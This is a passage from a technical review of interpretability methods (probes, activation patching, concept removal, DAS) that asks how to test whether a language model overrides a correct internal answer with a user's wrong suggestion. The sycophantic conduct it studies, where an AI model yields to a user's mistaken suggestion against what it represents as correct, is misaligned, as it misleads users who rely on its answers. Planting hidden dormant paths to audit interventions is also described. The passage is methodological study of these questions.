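The causal tests changed only what the output positions receive from the token for $D$. An attention layer compares a position's query vector with the key vector at each earlier position. The better the match, the more of the earlier position's value vector it copies. Darade and Thorat first blocked the output positions from attending to the token for $D$. Blocking this attention in layers 2 to 9 reduced accuracy only to 91%, but blocking it in layer 1 as well reduced accuracy to 35%. The output therefore depends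 mostly on information that leaves this token very early. The quotient is already highly decodable by then, so the timing doesn't show whether the output positions use the quotient.

The researchers replaced the keys and values of the token for $D$ with a donor's at every layer, but only when the output positions attended to that token. The donor differed in one of the three numbers and always had a different answer. If this route carried the quotient, changing any of the three numbers should affect the output.

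| Donor differs in | Model keeps its original answer | Model gives the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ | 100% | 0% |
| $B$ | 100% | 0% |
| $D$ | 0% | 99.84% |

For example, when $N = 510$ is the donor for 500, the quotient changes from 71 to 72 and the correct digit from 1 to 2, but the patched model should still answer 1. The route carries the requested position but not the quotient, at least not in a form that affects the answer. A search for a small set of attention routes that could do the task supports this. With about a fifth of the connections kept, accuracy was 93.4%, and $N$, $B$ and $D$ mostly reached the output positions separately.

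Darade and Thorat don't conclude that the models never compute the quotient. They did not work out how the output positions combine the three numbers, and a quotient could form there. Patching one route could also miss a duplicate signal if another route carries the same information and dominates when the two disagree. The models are small and learned only this task, and the quotient is a step in a calculation rather than a competing answer. But a study of overrides could easily make the same mistake if it found the correct answer at a position from which that answer never reaches the output.

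In other models, probes and causal tests agree. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, trained a one-layer transformer to compute $a^2 - b^2$ modulo 113. The model could have subtracted one square from the other or multiplied $a+b$ by $a-b$. Linear probes decoded the squares almost perfectly and failed on the sum and difference. Removing the parts of the network that compute the squares confirmed that the model uses the squares, while erasing the squares with LEACE gave only weak support for this.

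### The full test for an override

Suppose the model outputs the user's wrong suggestion, but probes show that the correct answer led at layer 20 and had faded by layer 30. We can restore the correct answer's representation after layer 30 and check whether the model now outputs that answer. In a separate run, we can remove the representation at layer 20 and check whether the suggestion wins by a different margin.

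We use the three-number stream to work out what to expect. On our conflict item, a positive score means that the early answer wins. To restore the early answer at layer 20, we reset the number that held it to its layer-10 value. To remove the early answer, we set that number to zero at layer 10. We assume that later layers change the early answer only in response to what they receive, and that they fetch the rival answer from the prompt.

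| Fate of the early answer | Normal score | Restored at layer 20 | Removed at layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outweighed | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Cancelled | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Over-cancelled | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| Re-encoded | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Unread | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If the rival merely outweighs the early answer, restoring the early answer does nothing because it is still there. Removing it provides the evidence instead, because the rival's lead grows from 1 to 3. If a later layer exactly cancels the early answer, that is a real override, but removing the early answer before that layer doesn't change the output. So if removal has no effect, that alone doesn't rule out an override.

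For a cancelled answer, we can also use the method of Janiak and colleagues, who hid an earlier output from the heads that erase it but left it in the residual stream. In the toy example, the later layer would then have nothing to cancel, and the score would be 2 − 1 = +1.

In a real model, we should restore the answer only to a strength that occurs naturally. We can get a suitable value by running the model on the same question without the user's suggestion. We should take it from the layer we are intervening on, since a value from layer 20 could be far too weak or too strong at layer 30.

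We also need to repeat both interventions with random directions of equal size. This controls for general damage, but it is a weak control. In a space of $d$ dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a random push typically moves a given readout about 1/64 as far as an equal push straight along it. For removal, the random directions should also carry as much variance as the tested direction, because removing a direction along which activations barely vary changes little.

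A stricter control is to push equally far towards a wrong answer that nobody suggested. Suppose the correct answer is C, the user suggests B, and restoring C makes the model output C in 70% of cases. If the same push towards D makes it output D in 68% of cases, we have shown only that these directions control the output near the end of the network. If it outputs D in only 20% of cases, the model was probably still closer to C than to wrong answers nobody suggested. That could still reflect a general preference for C, so we need the removal test as well.

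The chess study comes closest to this design because it both cut the look-ahead and steered the network. However, the steering changed a general preference about threats and did not restore the winning move. Neither of the two studies of social pressure removed the correct answer at an early layer.

### Damage to other properties

One objection to removal is that it also damages whatever correlates with the property. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured this in BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door". They edited the representation of whether the subject is singular or plural, then used separately trained probes to check the result. Completeness, $C$, measures how closely the probe's output for the subject matches the intended one. Selectivity, $S$, measures how little the output for the other noun, "keys",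 changes. (This is different from Hewitt and Liang's selectivity.) Reliability combines the two:

$$R = \frac{2CS}{C+S}$$

At the last layer, iterative projection had a completeness of 0.33 and a selectivity of 0.78, for a reliability of 0.46. AlterRep, a related method, uses the same kind of probes but pushes the activation to the opposite value. It had a completeness of 1.00 and a selectivity of 0.72, for a reliability of 0.83. At every layer, methods that changed the value were more reliable than methods that removed it, although no method was reliable at all layers.

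The comparison may somewhat understate how well removal works. A perfect removal should make the probe output 50% for singular and 50% for plural, but the probe was never trained on activations for nouns with no number, so its output for them may mean little. Canby and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves. They also tested only two removal methods, neither of them LEACE. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied the same measures to a larger model, Llama-3-8B.

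For an override test, swapping the correct answer for another therefore seems safer than deleting it. We should also check with a separate probe that the suggested answer has not changed. If we train the probes only on conflict items, where the two labels depend on each other, editing one hypothesis will probably edit the other too.

### Activations outside the normal range

Even an edit that uses only natural values can produce an unnatural activation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with activations that fill a circle. If the radius is 1, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre. They found similar shifts with several common methods,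 including DAS and patching along a difference in means.

Such a shift is harmless if later layers ignore it, but if it activates a path that ordinary inputs never use, the model may give the expected answer for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can detect this. They planted hidden paths in four language models with up to seven billion parameters. The paths stayed inactive on every benchmark prompt, and switching them off showed which successful interventions had depended on them.

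One check is to measure how far the edited activation lies from normal ones. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", this did worse than chance in every model, with AUCs between 0.21 and 0.46. The interventions that worked through a planted path tended to produce activations closer to normal ones. Liu and Chen had more success with a check on the later layers. They kept each later neuron within its range from ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared.

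By this check, at most 0.8% of successful interventions in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one kind of intervention on subject–verb agreement, in which the researchers had barred DAS from using the directions most likely to contain the real signal. These numbers could be too low, because the check often misses paths in which every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual.

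### Later layers that repair the damage

A model may use a hypothesis and still give the same output after we remove it. Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information at one layer of BERT and trained new probes on the layers after it. These probes lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy when the removal was at one of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points when it was higher up. The early layers may have kept the information in a non-linear form that later layers made linear again. The input in this version of the experiment also included the word itself, so later layers may have computed its part of speech again.

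Some components also seem to act as backups. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites earlier work on components of large language models that are normally inactive but take over when researchers disable another component.

We can detect some of this by refitting probes after the intervention to see whether the hypothesis returns. If it does, we can remove it again at each later layer, as *LEACE* does with a procedure called concept scrubbing. That makes recovery harder, but it changes the model more, and we can no longer tell which layer needed the information.

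### Swaps that work through a dormant path

Makelov and colleagues also describe how a swap can succeed along a direction that the model doesn't use. Their toy network turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers and adds them up with weights of 0, 2 and 1:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. Only the third carries the input to the output.

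With an input of 1 and a donor of 5, swapping the component along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the first two numbers, changes the hidden activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as the donor's. The swap uses the variation in the first number to change the second, although neither carries the input to the output in a normal run.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". They used DAS to find a direction inside an MLP that seemed to encode the order of the names. Swapping only the activation's component along this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 47%, but replacing the whole MLP activation increased the preference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that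 the MLP's output weights map to zero, the reduction fell from 47% to 13.5%. They regard this drop as a sign of a dormant path.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test also rejects the direction that Makelov and colleagues accept in the toy network. Part of the third number's direction lies where the output weights cancel out. When they remove that part, the swap changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5.

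The result depends on whether the shortened vector that remains is rescaled to length 1. Wu and colleagues use it without rescaling, whereas Makelov and colleagues swap the whole component along its direction, which means rescaling it. With rescaling, the output is 5 again, but the misleading direction also passes the test, because the toy network has a single output and only one direction affects that output. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling.

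Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak because the swap changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that this measure is too strict when several components share a signal. The comparison with the whole MLP seems more informative than either side's test. By Tanyel and Ayvaz's approximation, the rest of the MLP activation must push the answer back by about 55%, so the 47% doesn't reflect what the MLP contributes in a normal run.

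Linear probes usually read the residual stream, where the problem seems smaller. There, patching along a DAS direction reduced the preference for the correct name by 141%, reversing it on average. Attention heads in later layers use this signal to choose the name. Deleting the part of the direction that their query weights ignore lowered the effect only to 128%, and replacing the whole activation gave 124%.
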